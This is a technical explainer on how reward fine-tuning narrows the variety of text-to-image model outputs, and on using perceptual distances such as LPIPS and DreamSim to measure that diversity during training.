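# Keeping image generators varied during reward fine-tuning: LPIPS, DreamSim and other diagnostics

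## Why fine-tuning on a reward narrows what an image model draws

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs that make an image out of random noise. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. The resulting base model imitates that collection, including its dull and badly composed pictures, so developers often add a second stage called reward fine-tuning. In this stage, the model generates images, another network called the reward model scores each one for beauty, human preference or match to the prompt, and developers adjust the image model to raise the score.

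Fine-tuning an image model on a reward usually raises its reward score, but it can also cause diversity collapse, the loss of variety among images made from one prompt with different random seeds. For example, a base model that draws sixteen different wolves from one prompt may draw nearly the same wolf every time after heavy fine-tuning.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a clean image, mix in a random amount of Gaussian noise, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy image and the prompt. A network that can do this can also make images from nothing. Sampling starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and removes a little of it at each of $T$ steps until an image, $x_0$, remains. In most samplers, as Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set out, each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution:

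$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the slightly cleaner image the network computes, and $\sigma_t$ is a fixed noise level for step $t$. Black and colleagues used 50 steps. Their base model, Stable Diffusion, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Most samplers also use classifier-free guidance, which computes a second prediction without the prompt at each step and pushes the result away from it. This makes images follow their prompts more closely.

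In a flow model, the network learns a velocity, the direction in which a partly noisy image should move, and the sampler follows it from noise to picture. The usual sampler adds no noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the picture.

In both designs, once the prompt is fixed, all the variety comes from random numbers. A model has collapsed when it turns nearly all starting noise into much the same image, instead of turning different noise into different images.

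Rewards come in several kinds. The LAION aesthetics predictor, a common choice for beauty, is a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images and doesn't take the prompt as input. PickScore and HPSv2 do, and they were trained on people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. An object detector or a few lines of code that measure file size can also serve as a reward.

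### Two ways to train on a reward

Write $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ for the distribution of images that the model makes from prompt $c$, and $r(x_0,c)$ for the reward. The simplest goal is to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\ x_0\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\,[\,r(x_0,c)\,]$$

Black and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, in a method they named denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). They treat the denoising steps as a series of decisions. The situation at each decision consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward arrives only at the end. The gradient of $J$ is then

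$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The formula makes every step on the way to a high-scoring image more likely. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, but each step is Gaussian, so its log-probability can be computed exactly. The formula never differentiates $r$, so the reward can be a black box. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round and standardised each reward against a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt, so that images below the average for their prompt became less likely.

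GRPO (group relative policy optimization) came to image models from language models. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes how GRPO replaces that network with a plain average. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images. In the notation of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, image $i$ gets the advantage

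$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and this number takes the place of the raw reward. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply the idea to image generators; Flow-GRPO adds random steps to a flow model's sampler, because the method needs them to explore.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for variety because the pressure toward the top-scoring image need not fade as the images in a group grow alike, and it vanishes only when their rewards tie. For example, three images with rewards 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 get the same advantages as three with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

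The other family of methods uses the gradient of the reward directly. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a neural network trained to imitate people's preferences is differentiable, although the preferences themselves are not, and warns that optimising an imperfect reward model directly can be risky. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs the sampler, scores the final image, and backpropagates the score through the reward model and the sampling steps into the generator's weights. Backpropagating through all 50 steps takes a lot of computation and the gradients tend to explode, so they mostly backpropagated through only the last few steps, or just the last one. They also froze the original network and trained small added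 weight matrices (LoRA).

ReFL, a slightly older method, stops at a random step late in the process, predicts the finished image in one step, and scores that prediction. Clark and colleagues showed that ReFL and DRaFT are special cases of one algorithm. They also reported that DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. With such fast training, their images improved at first but then collapsed into near-copies of one another.

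### What the best possible model would draw

All of these methods can chase the plain average $J$. Black and colleagues did just that, and picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. A common alternative is to charge the model for moving away from the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. For one prompt, with $p$ the fine-tuned distribution, the KL-penalised objective is

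$$J_\beta(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departure. This objective has an exact solution, and a short derivation gives it. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes $r(x) = \beta\,[\ln p^*(x) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(x) + \ln Z]$. Put this into $J_\beta$, and the terms in $p_{\text{base}}$ cancel:

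$$J_\beta(p) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$. So the best possible model samples from $p^*$, the reward-weighted distribution, which multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by the exponential of the scaled reward.

Now compare two images $x$ and $y$ under this optimum:

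$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}\; e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

If $x$ scores even slightly higher than $y$, the exponential grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Liu and colleagues state that, in this limit, if a single image has the highest reward and the base model can produce it, that image ends up with all the probability. When several images tie for the highest reward, the exponential between any two of them equals one at every $\beta$, so they keep the proportions that the base model gave them.

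Suppose that for the prompt "a wolf" the base model draws photographs 50% of the time, watercolours 30% and fantasy paintings 20%, and that the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the weights before normalising are 0.5, $0.3\,e^{0.5} \approx 0.49$ and $0.2\,e \approx 0.54$. They add up to about 1.54, so fantasy paintings get $0.54/1.54 \approx 0.35$ of the probability. The last column below gives the effective number of types, the exponential of the entropy $-\sum p\ln p$, which is 3 when the three types are equally likely and 1 when only one type remains.

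| | Photograph | Watercolour | Fantasy painting | Mean reward | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

Variety increases at first, because mild optimisation moves probability toward the type that the base model rarely drew, making the mix of types more even. Only strong optimisation destroys variety, and by then it adds little reward. Between $\beta = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the mean reward rises by 0.11 while most of the remaining variety disappears.

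The effective number does not always rise at first. With the rewards reversed, so that photographs score 1 and fantasy paintings 0, it has already fallen to 2.3 at $\beta = 1$. Whether a little optimisation increases variety depends on whether the reward model gives its high scores to the kinds of image the base model rarely draws.

The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward, since only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. If scores between 0 and 1 are rescaled to lie between 0 and 10, $\beta$ must be ten times larger to have the same effect.

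### Three failures that often come together

Many authors use "reward hacking" for almost anything that goes wrong while a score rises. Three of these problems are worth separating, because a measurement that detects one can easily miss the others. The prompt "a lighthouse on a cliff" can illustrate all three.

Reward hacking, in the strict sense, means that the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Black and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on prompts asking for set numbers of animals, with rewards from LLaVA, a vision-language model that can be fooled by text inside a picture. The generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. In this case the hack was also a failure to follow the prompt, but a model can hack its reward and still follow the prompt. The lighthouses could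 stay varied, and stay on their cliffs, while their colours grow increasingly lurid because the reward model scores lurid colours highly.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) report a similar case. They trained Janus-Pro, a non-diffusion image generator, on a preference score and an object detector together. The images looked over-saturated and often had distorted objects or duplicated limbs. Yet on WISE, a benchmark that grades images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, the consistency grade rose from 0.24 to 0.32 and the realism grade from 0.36 to 0.48. The higher realism grade is hard to reconcile with reward hacking. None of the metrics they tracked measures variety, so the evidence is only suggestive.

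A model with diversity collapse alone would draw the same excellent, correctly placed lighthouse for every seed. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) show six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn from a model they trained with DRaFT on PickScore. The images vary less in pose and background than the base model's. The prompt mentions neither, so losing this variation doesn't violate it, and each image on its own may be just what the user wanted.

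Loss of prompt fidelity means that images show less of what the prompt asks for than the base model's images did. For example, a model asked for a quick pencil sketch of the lighthouse might return handsome, varied, highly detailed paintings. Clark and colleagues found that after a large DRaFT run on a mixture of rewards, the model sometimes made detailed images even when the prompt called for a simple drawing. People may well like the paintings better, in which case the preference score is accurate even though the images aren't the sketches the prompt asked for.

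Base models often don't follow prompts very faithfully. Reward fine-tuning can also improve this a great deal, at least on the skills that the reward checks. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions, *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.50 for counting and 0.24 for position, while Flow-GRPO reaches 0.95 and 0.99.

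### Is the reward at fault, or the objective?

Clark and colleagues found that their model collapsed onto one kind of high-scoring image, which they wrote "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". On this view, collapse is useful because it exposes a gap between what people want and what the reward model measures, and the remedy is a better reward model. They also tried to weaken the reward's effect by randomly switching off most of the aesthetic predictor's units during training (dropout), but the images collapsed even at a rate of 95%.

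Jena and colleagues disagree. They claim to prove that maximising expected reward makes collapse unavoidable, whatever the reward. They treat the choice of $p$ as a problem in the calculus of variations and conclude that the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image. Their conclusion is correct, but it has a shorter proof. The expected reward cannot exceed the highest reward, and it equals the highest reward only if every image with nonzero probability has that reward. So the optimal distributions are exactly those that draw only top-scoring images.

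Adding dropout to the reward does not prevent this narrowing either, because the reward averaged over the random switching is still a fixed reward with its own top-scoring images.

The proof is sound, but it relies on several assumptions. It assumes that $p$ can be any distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this and respond that even small LoRA updates lead to severe loss of variety in practice, which is an observation rather than part of the proof. The proof also assumes that there is no penalty. With any $\beta$ above zero, the optimum is the reward-weighted distribution, which keeps some probability (though perhaps very little) on every image the base model can draw. Finally, the proof concerns only the end point of optimisation, so it doesn't show how much variety a run has lost by the time you stop it.

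The most important assumption for the dispute concerns the shape of the reward. The lemma as stated has a single best image. The appendix allows ties but assumes that the reward is "not flat" at its maximum, and some rewards are rather flat. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A fine-tuned multimodal language model that scores how well an image matches the prompt tied on 149. Not all of these ties are at the top score, but they show how coarse such rewards can be. If every picture with two clearly visible dogs gets the top score for "two dogs", the set of best images is vast, and a model that draws from all of it is exactly as optimal as one that always draws the same picture from it.

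Jena and colleagues are right that more accurate scoring alone will not prevent collapse. A reward that scores each image perfectly still leads the optimiser to a single image if that image scores highest. But how narrow the optimum is depends on the reward, and any reward that scores images one at a time is arguably at fault if the user wants variety. Perhaps "deficient" should cover such rewards too. If so, much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fault in the reward.

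Hong and colleagues, however, also trained on these two coarse rewards separately, and report simpler, object-centred scenes with less diversity. They judged this by eye, on images from Janus-Pro. If the result holds up, variety fell even where the optimum may not have required it, and the cause must lie partly in the training process.

Liu and colleagues describe a process that would narrow what a model draws. Reinforcement learning takes its gradient from images that the current model generates, so once the model drifts toward one high-scoring region, it samples that region more often and others less. A KL penalty also acts only through the generated images, so it does almost nothing to bring back a kind of image that the model has stopped drawing. Liu and colleagues refer to local minima in the optimisation landscape, but the penalised objective has only one optimum when $p$ can be any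 distribution, so if the model gets stuck, the cause has to be finite samples and the limits of the network. As evidence, they plot the spread of images shrinking steadily during GRPO training, but a narrow optimum would produce the same plots. A cleaner test would be to train on a reward that gives every acceptable image the maximum score and measure whether variety still falls.

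## How LPIPS and DreamSim measure the difference between two images

To find out whether variety falls during training, you need a number for how different two images look. Averaging the squared differences between their pixels can mislead, even for very simple images. If you shift a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, four pixels to the right, most people would call it the same picture. But every black pixel now sits where a white one was, and vice versa, so with black as 0 and white as 1 the mean squared difference is 1, the largest possible. A blank grey image differs from the original stripes by only 0.25, because each of its pixels is off by a half, so by this measure it is closer to them than the shifted stripes are.

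Pixel differences can also understate a visible change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values rather little. The opposite error, the one with the stripes, is more dangerous when monitoring a fine-tuned generator, because a model that draws the same wolf every time, a little further left or right, would get a high score for variety.

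A perceptual distance is a learned replacement for the pixel difference, meant to match how different two images look to people. LPIPS calculates this distance by comparing the images' internal features in an image network, position by position. DreamSim instead compares their embeddings, which are vectors that networks use to represent whole images.

### LPIPS: features compared position by position

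An image classifier such as AlexNet passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer's output is a grid, and each cell of the grid holds a list of numbers, one per channel, describing the part of the image around that position. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, turns these outputs into a distance in four steps:

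1. Run both images through the same network and keep the outputs of several layers (five, for AlexNet).
2. In every cell, rescale the list of numbers to length one.
3. Subtract the two images' lists for the same cell, multiply each channel by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the cells of each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, this is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2$$

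where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid at layer $l$, $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the rescaled list in row $h$ and column $w$, $w_l$ holds the weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and in one cell the first image gives (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3). Rescaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, so with both weights at 1 the cell contributes (−0.2)² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second image had given (6, 8), the cell would contribute nothing, because rescaling removes any change that multiplies all the channels by the same factor.

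The AlexNet version of LPIPS has 1,152 weights, one per channel. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the measured distance between two images. About half of the weights ended up at exactly zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% of those in the last.

Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to human choices. People saw a patch of a photograph, 64 pixels on a side, with two damaged copies, and picked the one closer to the original. The patches were small partly so that people would focus on low-level features rather than the subject of the picture. Some of the damage came from ordinary operations such as blur, noise, JPEG compression and small shifts, and some from neural networks that reproduced the patch imperfectly. The test data also included the outputs of real algorithms that sharpen, colour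 or enlarge images. The full dataset has 484,000 judgments.

People judging such patches match one another's choices only 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance matches people's choices 63.2% of the time and LPIPS with AlexNet 69.8%, so LPIPS closes roughly 60% of the gap between pixel distance and people. Little of this improvement comes from the fitted weights, since AlexNet's features with every one of those weights set to 1 already reach 68.9%. A network with random, untrained features reaches only 64.3%, so most of the improvement comes from what AlexNet learned by classifying photographs.

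LPIPS is also less affected by small shifts than older measures. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), shifting the reference patches by two pixels lowered the scores of two traditional metrics by about 18 points, and that of LPIPS by about 3, on a test of how well metrics predict whether people see any difference. But *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) gives an example in which a one-pixel shift, too small for people to notice, reverses which of two images LPIPS rates as closer to a third. Larger shifts are a more basic problem, because the formula compares each cell only with the cell at the same position.

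Each judgment in this data concerned two damaged versions of one image patch, not two separate pictures of a dog. That is the right test for image compression but a rather poor one for judging how varied sixteen images of a wolf are when each comes from a different random seed.

### DreamSim: one embedding per image

For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected human judgments on images much more like those wolves. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images in threes, with the same short prompt for all three ("An image of a" followed by a category such as an animal or a food). Images in a triplet therefore share a subject but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or number of objects. People chose which of two images looked more like the third.

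Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that people make instantly and agree on. They began with 100,000 triplets and collected votes over ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as a valid vote disagreed with the earlier ones. This left 20,019 triplets, with about seven unanimous votes each. They used 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test.

The metric itself joins the embeddings of three existing networks: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source implementation of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from images alone, with no captions or labels. DreamSim places the three vectors end to end, which gives an embedding $f(x)$ of 1,792 numbers, and computes the cosine distance

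$$D(x,\tilde x)=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

This is zero when the two embeddings point the same way, and it grows with the angle between them.

Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on the human choices. Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the distances from the reference to images A and B, and let $y$ be 1 if people chose B and −1 if they chose A. The training loss for the triplet is

$$L=\max\big(0,\ 0.05-y\,(d_A-d_B)\big)$$

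If people chose B and the distances are 0.30 to A and 0.28 to B, B is correctly closer, but by only 0.02. That is 0.03 short of the required 0.05 margin, so the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the two distances further apart. Once B is closer by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. To avoid overfitting such a small dataset, DreamSim trains added LoRA matrices that amount to about 0.67% of each network's parameters.

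DreamSim's training loss only rewards correct ordering by a small margin, so a distance of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that two images look twice as different as a pair at 0.2. The same is largely true of LPIPS, whose weights also come from choices between two candidates. Averaging these distances over a set of images treats them as amounts of visual difference, which the training doesn't guarantee they are.

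The table shows how often each metric agreed with people on the 2,120 test triplets, where guessing would get 50%. The codes after some names give the size of the vision transformer, the type of network that produces these embeddings.

| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel differences (PSNR) | 57.1% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 70.7% |
| CLIP, B/32 | 83.1% |
| OpenCLIP, B/32 | 87.6% |
| DINO, B/16 | 90.1% |
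| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO joined, no fine-tuning | 90.8% |
| OpenCLIP, B/32, fine-tuned on the triplets | 95.5% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

DreamSim's 96.2% is not directly comparable with the 69.8% that LPIPS scored on its own test, because the DreamSim test includes only triplets on which everyone agreed. A perfect metric could therefore score 100% on those triplets, while even people score only 73.9% on the LPIPS patches. The metrics can be compared fairly within the table, where LPIPS disagrees with people on 29% of the triplets, plain DINO on 10% and DreamSim on 4%.

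Joining the networks matters less than fine-tuning them. Without fine-tuning, the joined embedding scores 0.7 points higher than DINO alone. With fine-tuning, the full DreamSim scores 0.7 points higher than OpenCLIP alone, or about 15 triplets out of 2,120. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, since retraining DreamSim from five different random seeds gave scores between 95.1% and 96.3%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports similar accuracy for several single networks after the same kind of fine-tuning. A single fine-tuned network is probably good enough for most monitoring.

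The test set excludes the four-fifths of the original triplets on which raters weren't unanimous, so the 96.2% doesn't show how DreamSim orders pairs that people find hard. Fu and colleagues also left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because the generator drew them badly. Human faces appear in fewer than 0.5% of the images, and they describe pictures containing people as outside the metric's domain, which is a problem for anyone fine-tuning a portrait generator. All the images came from one early version of Stable Diffusion and from prompts with a single subject, whereas the prompts in a fine-tuning run are often longer and more complex.

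Some evidence suggests that DreamSim works on other images too. Fu and colleagues used each of five metrics to find the nearest neighbours of real images in a large collection, then asked people which result was most similar to the query. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, people preferred DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7% and DINO's 19.5%, where chance would be 20%. On ordinary photographs, DreamSim led DINO by 33.6% to 28.1%, a much smaller lead than its results on the test triplets would suggest.

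### What each one responds to

LPIPS is sensitive to where things are and to the exact texture at each spot. *Image Quality Assessment* (2020), which introduced a rival metric called DISTS, shows this with a picture of grass. It compares the original with a copy damaged by JPEG compression and with a fresh sample of the same grass, whose blades are in different places. People rate the fresh sample as better, but LPIPS gives the damaged copy a better score because its blades are still in the right places.

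DISTS, which tolerates this kind of replacement, agrees with people on 86.0% of Fu and colleagues' test triplets, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS. Like LPIPS, DISTS uses an older convolutional network, so much of LPIPS's trouble with generated images probably comes from comparing them position by position rather than from the age of its features.

To test what affects DreamSim's choices, Fu and colleagues altered the triplets and counted how often the choice changed. Mirroring the reference image had the least effect. Removing the colour, shading or structure had more, and replacing the foreground with noise had more effect than replacing the background. They also compared each metric's choices on random photographs with those made by simple measurements. LPIPS chose the image with the more similar background colours 64.7% of the time, and DreamSim did so 58.7% of the time. LPIPS chose the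 image in which each kind of object covered a more similar area 53.8% of the time, and DreamSim did so 58.7% of the time. These differences are modest, given that chance is 50%, but they are consistent with the other tests.

LPIPS and DreamSim should give different results on the following pairs. The entries are predictions based on how the metrics work and the tests above, so it would help to test a few such pairs from your own generator before relying on them.

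| Two images | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf facing left, and its mirror image | Large | Small |
| A lighthouse on a grassy cliff, and the same scene with the grass and waves drawn afresh | Large | Small |
| A small lighthouse on a wide, empty beach, and a small windmill at the same spot on the same beach | Small | Larger |
| A wolf standing in a snowfield, and a wolf lying down in the same snowfield | Fairly small | Larger |

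A collapsed model might well produce pairs like the first two. Its wolves could all be the same animal in the same style, sometimes mirrored and always with different details in the fur and snow, and their average LPIPS distance would still be high enough to suggest variety. The images in the last two pairs differ in ways that most users would care about, but only in a small part of the frame, so the matching background dominates the LPIPS average.

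Plain CLIP and DINO distances use the same cosine formula on embeddings that have not been fine-tuned on human choices. They tend to overlook colour. In the photograph test, OpenCLIP's choices agreed with overall colour similarity 54.1% of the time, DINO's 55.8%, DreamSim's 58.4% and LPIPS's 65.3%. A plain CLIP distance may therefore barely fall if a fine-tuned model gives every lighthouse the same orange sunset. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) used heatmaps to see which parts of an image affect a comparison. A few main objects or facial features dominated CLIP comparisons, while the structure of the whole image also affected those made with DINOv2, DINO's successor. They recommend DINOv2 for evaluating generators.

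For some purposes the choice of embedding hardly matters. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark in which systems generate the next page of a story, includes both DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity to the true next image. Across 32 system configurations, the average scores on the two measures have a correlation of −0.982, which is negative because one measures distance and the other similarity. But averaging over many images hides disagreements about individual pairs, and the benchmark compares images with a fixed target. The two measures might still disagree about sixteen images of one wolf, where the subject is constant and only finer differences remain.

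All of these distances also reduce every kind of difference to a single number. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a metric that takes a text prompt specifying which aspect of the images to compare.

### Adapting LPIPS to people's rankings

If LPIPS does badly on generated images, one remedy is to keep its features and retrain only the weights that combine them. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLPIPS*, using the AlexNet version of LPIPS. They gave 20 people ten target pictures each and asked them to reproduce each one with a text-to-image model, revising the prompt over ten attempts. Each person then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. Trinh and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs and trained LPIPS to put the higher-ranked image closer to the target by a margin of 0.03.

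Before this training, the rank correlation between LPIPS and the human rankings was 0.432, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. As a rule of thumb, this means LPIPS puts about 65 of every 100 pairs in the order the person chose, compared with 50 by chance. That is fairly close to its 70.7% on Fu and colleagues' triplets. The two results come from different groups of people doing different tasks, so together they make a fairly strong case that unadapted LPIPS is a weak guide to how similar two generated images look.

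The adapted version, CLPIPS, reached 0.524, or about 68 pairs in 100. Trinh and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between two raters, which rose from 0.60 to 0.68. These figures are higher than the rank correlations, but they measure nearly the same thing. When both raters assign ranks from 1 to 10, the version Trinh and colleagues use is about $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, so 0.432 becomes 0.60.

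Trinh and colleagues trained a single CLPIPS model on everyone's rankings, so it reflects the group's average taste, although the title calls it personalised. They acknowledge this, and say they haven't directly tested whether the new weights transfer to unseen images. They set aside 30% of the targets during training but don't make clear whether the correlations come from those targets alone, so some of the gain may be overfitting. Even if all of it is real, the gain is small compared with the gap between LPIPS and DreamSim on Fu and colleagues' triplets. New weights also can't make LPIPS match a wolf on the left of one image with a wolf on the right of another. Trinh and colleagues didn't run DreamSim on their rankings, which would have been the more useful comparison for anyone choosing a metric.

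### Cost, and which to use during a run

LPIPS is smaller than DreamSim. Its AlexNet version has 9.1 MB of convolutional layers, and the version that uses VGG, a larger network, has 58.9 MB. DreamSim runs three transformers of about 86 million weights each, roughly a gigabyte in total. Both take little compute compared with generating the images, since a diffusion sampler may run a larger network 50 times per image.

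The number of pairs matters more, since 16 images make 120 pairs. DreamSim needs one pass per image, then a quick calculation on two vectors of 1,792 numbers for each pair. LPIPS also needs only one pass per image if you store the layer outputs, but with AlexNet and images 224 pixels on a side, each comparison has to process about 485,000 numbers per image. Code that calls LPIPS separately on each pair runs the network 240 times instead of 16.

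DreamSim is a better default than LPIPS for comparing images made from one prompt with different seeds, because it was trained on almost exactly this kind of comparison. It first shrinks images to 224 by 224 pixels, so it will miss fine grain and other small-scale texture.

LPIPS is more useful for comparing images that the fine-tuned and base models generate from the same starting noise. If the layout stays the same, each position shows the same thing in both images, and LPIPS detects changes in texture and colour that DreamSim may miss. This distance measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the base model, not how varied its images are. LPIPS values also depend on the network and the image size, so they are comparable across a run only if both stay fixed.

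A plain embedding distance makes sense when the run already computes the embeddings. If the reward model is built on CLIP, as the LAION aesthetics predictor is, DINO embeddings are safer than CLIP embeddings. Fine-tuning on such a reward pushes images toward particular directions in CLIP's embedding space, so CLIP distances may change for reasons mostly unrelated to how varied the images look. DreamSim partly shares this problem because two of its three networks are versions of CLIP.

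Monitoring any of these distances is safer than training on them. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* found that metrics built on ordinary CLIP and DINO networks had almost no resistance to small pixel changes designed to mislead them. Training a generator to increase one of these distances could teach it to make such changes.

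## Turning pairwise distances into a diversity score

A perceptual distance compares two images, but to follow a fine-tuning run you need one number for the whole model at each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). The simplest choice is the average distance over many pairs of images, and DreamSim diversity is one such average. It is easy to calculate, but papers calculate it in different ways, and very different sets of images can have the same average.

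### Which images to compare

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a list of prompts and keep it for the whole run.
2. Choose a list of random seeds, and generate one image per seed for every prompt.
3. Compute each image's embedding.
4. For each prompt, average the distances between all pairs of its images.
5. Average the results over the prompts.

Liu and colleagues, whose fine-tuning method is called DRIFT, use 40 prompts and 40 images per prompt, which makes 1,600 images for each model they test. Write $e_i^k$ for the DreamSim embedding of image $i$ for prompt $k$. Their DreamSim diversity is the plain average of $D_1,\dots,D_{40}$, where

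$$D_k=\frac{1}{780}\sum_{i<j}\|e_i^k-e_j^k\|^2$$

Each prompt has 40 · 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of images, so $D_k$ is the average squared distance for prompt $k$. Only images from the same prompt are compared. A wolf and a lighthouse look different even when a model has collapsed badly, so including such pairs would hide the collapse.

Liu and colleagues use the same seeds for every model. Two models that start from the same noise share some of the random variation in their scores, and that part largely cancels when you compare them. The sampler settings also have to be the same for every model. Stronger classifier-free guidance, for instance, usually makes the images generated from a prompt more alike, so changing it halfway through a run would look like an effect of training. The evaluation settings can differ from those used in training. Liu and colleagues train Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a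 16-step sampler that adds noise at most steps, then evaluate it with a 40-step sampler that adds none.

The choice of prompts also affects the score. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 0.359 on simple animal prompts and 0.378 on prompts for photographs and paintings. A diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without the base model's score on the same prompts.

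### Squared distances, cosine distances and variances

In Liu and colleagues' DRIFT experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a DreamSim diversity of 0.748, about twice the values above. Those values are for the same base model, but Liu, Xiao and colleagues report the variance of the embeddings instead of the average squared distance between them.

The two are closely related. Let $\bar e$ be the average of a prompt's $N$ embeddings, and let $a_i=e_i-\bar e$. Then

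$$\|e_i-e_j\|^2=\|a_i\|^2+\|a_j\|^2-2\,a_i\cdot a_j$$

Sum this over all pairs. The $a_i$ add up to zero, so the total comes to $N\sum_i\|a_i\|^2$. Dividing by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)/2$, gives

$$\text{mean squared distance}=\frac{2}{N-1}\sum_i\|a_i\|^2=2s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance, added up over all the coordinates of the embedding. This holds for any embeddings.

If every embedding has length one, there is also a link to the cosine distance, because

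$$\|e_i-e_j\|^2=1+1-2\cos(e_i,e_j)=2\,\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, the mean squared distance is twice the mean cosine distance, and the mean cosine distance equals the variance. DreamSim's distance is a cosine distance, so averaging its output gives half the value of the formula with squared distances. Some code doesn't rescale the embeddings, so it's worth checking the lengths of a few first.

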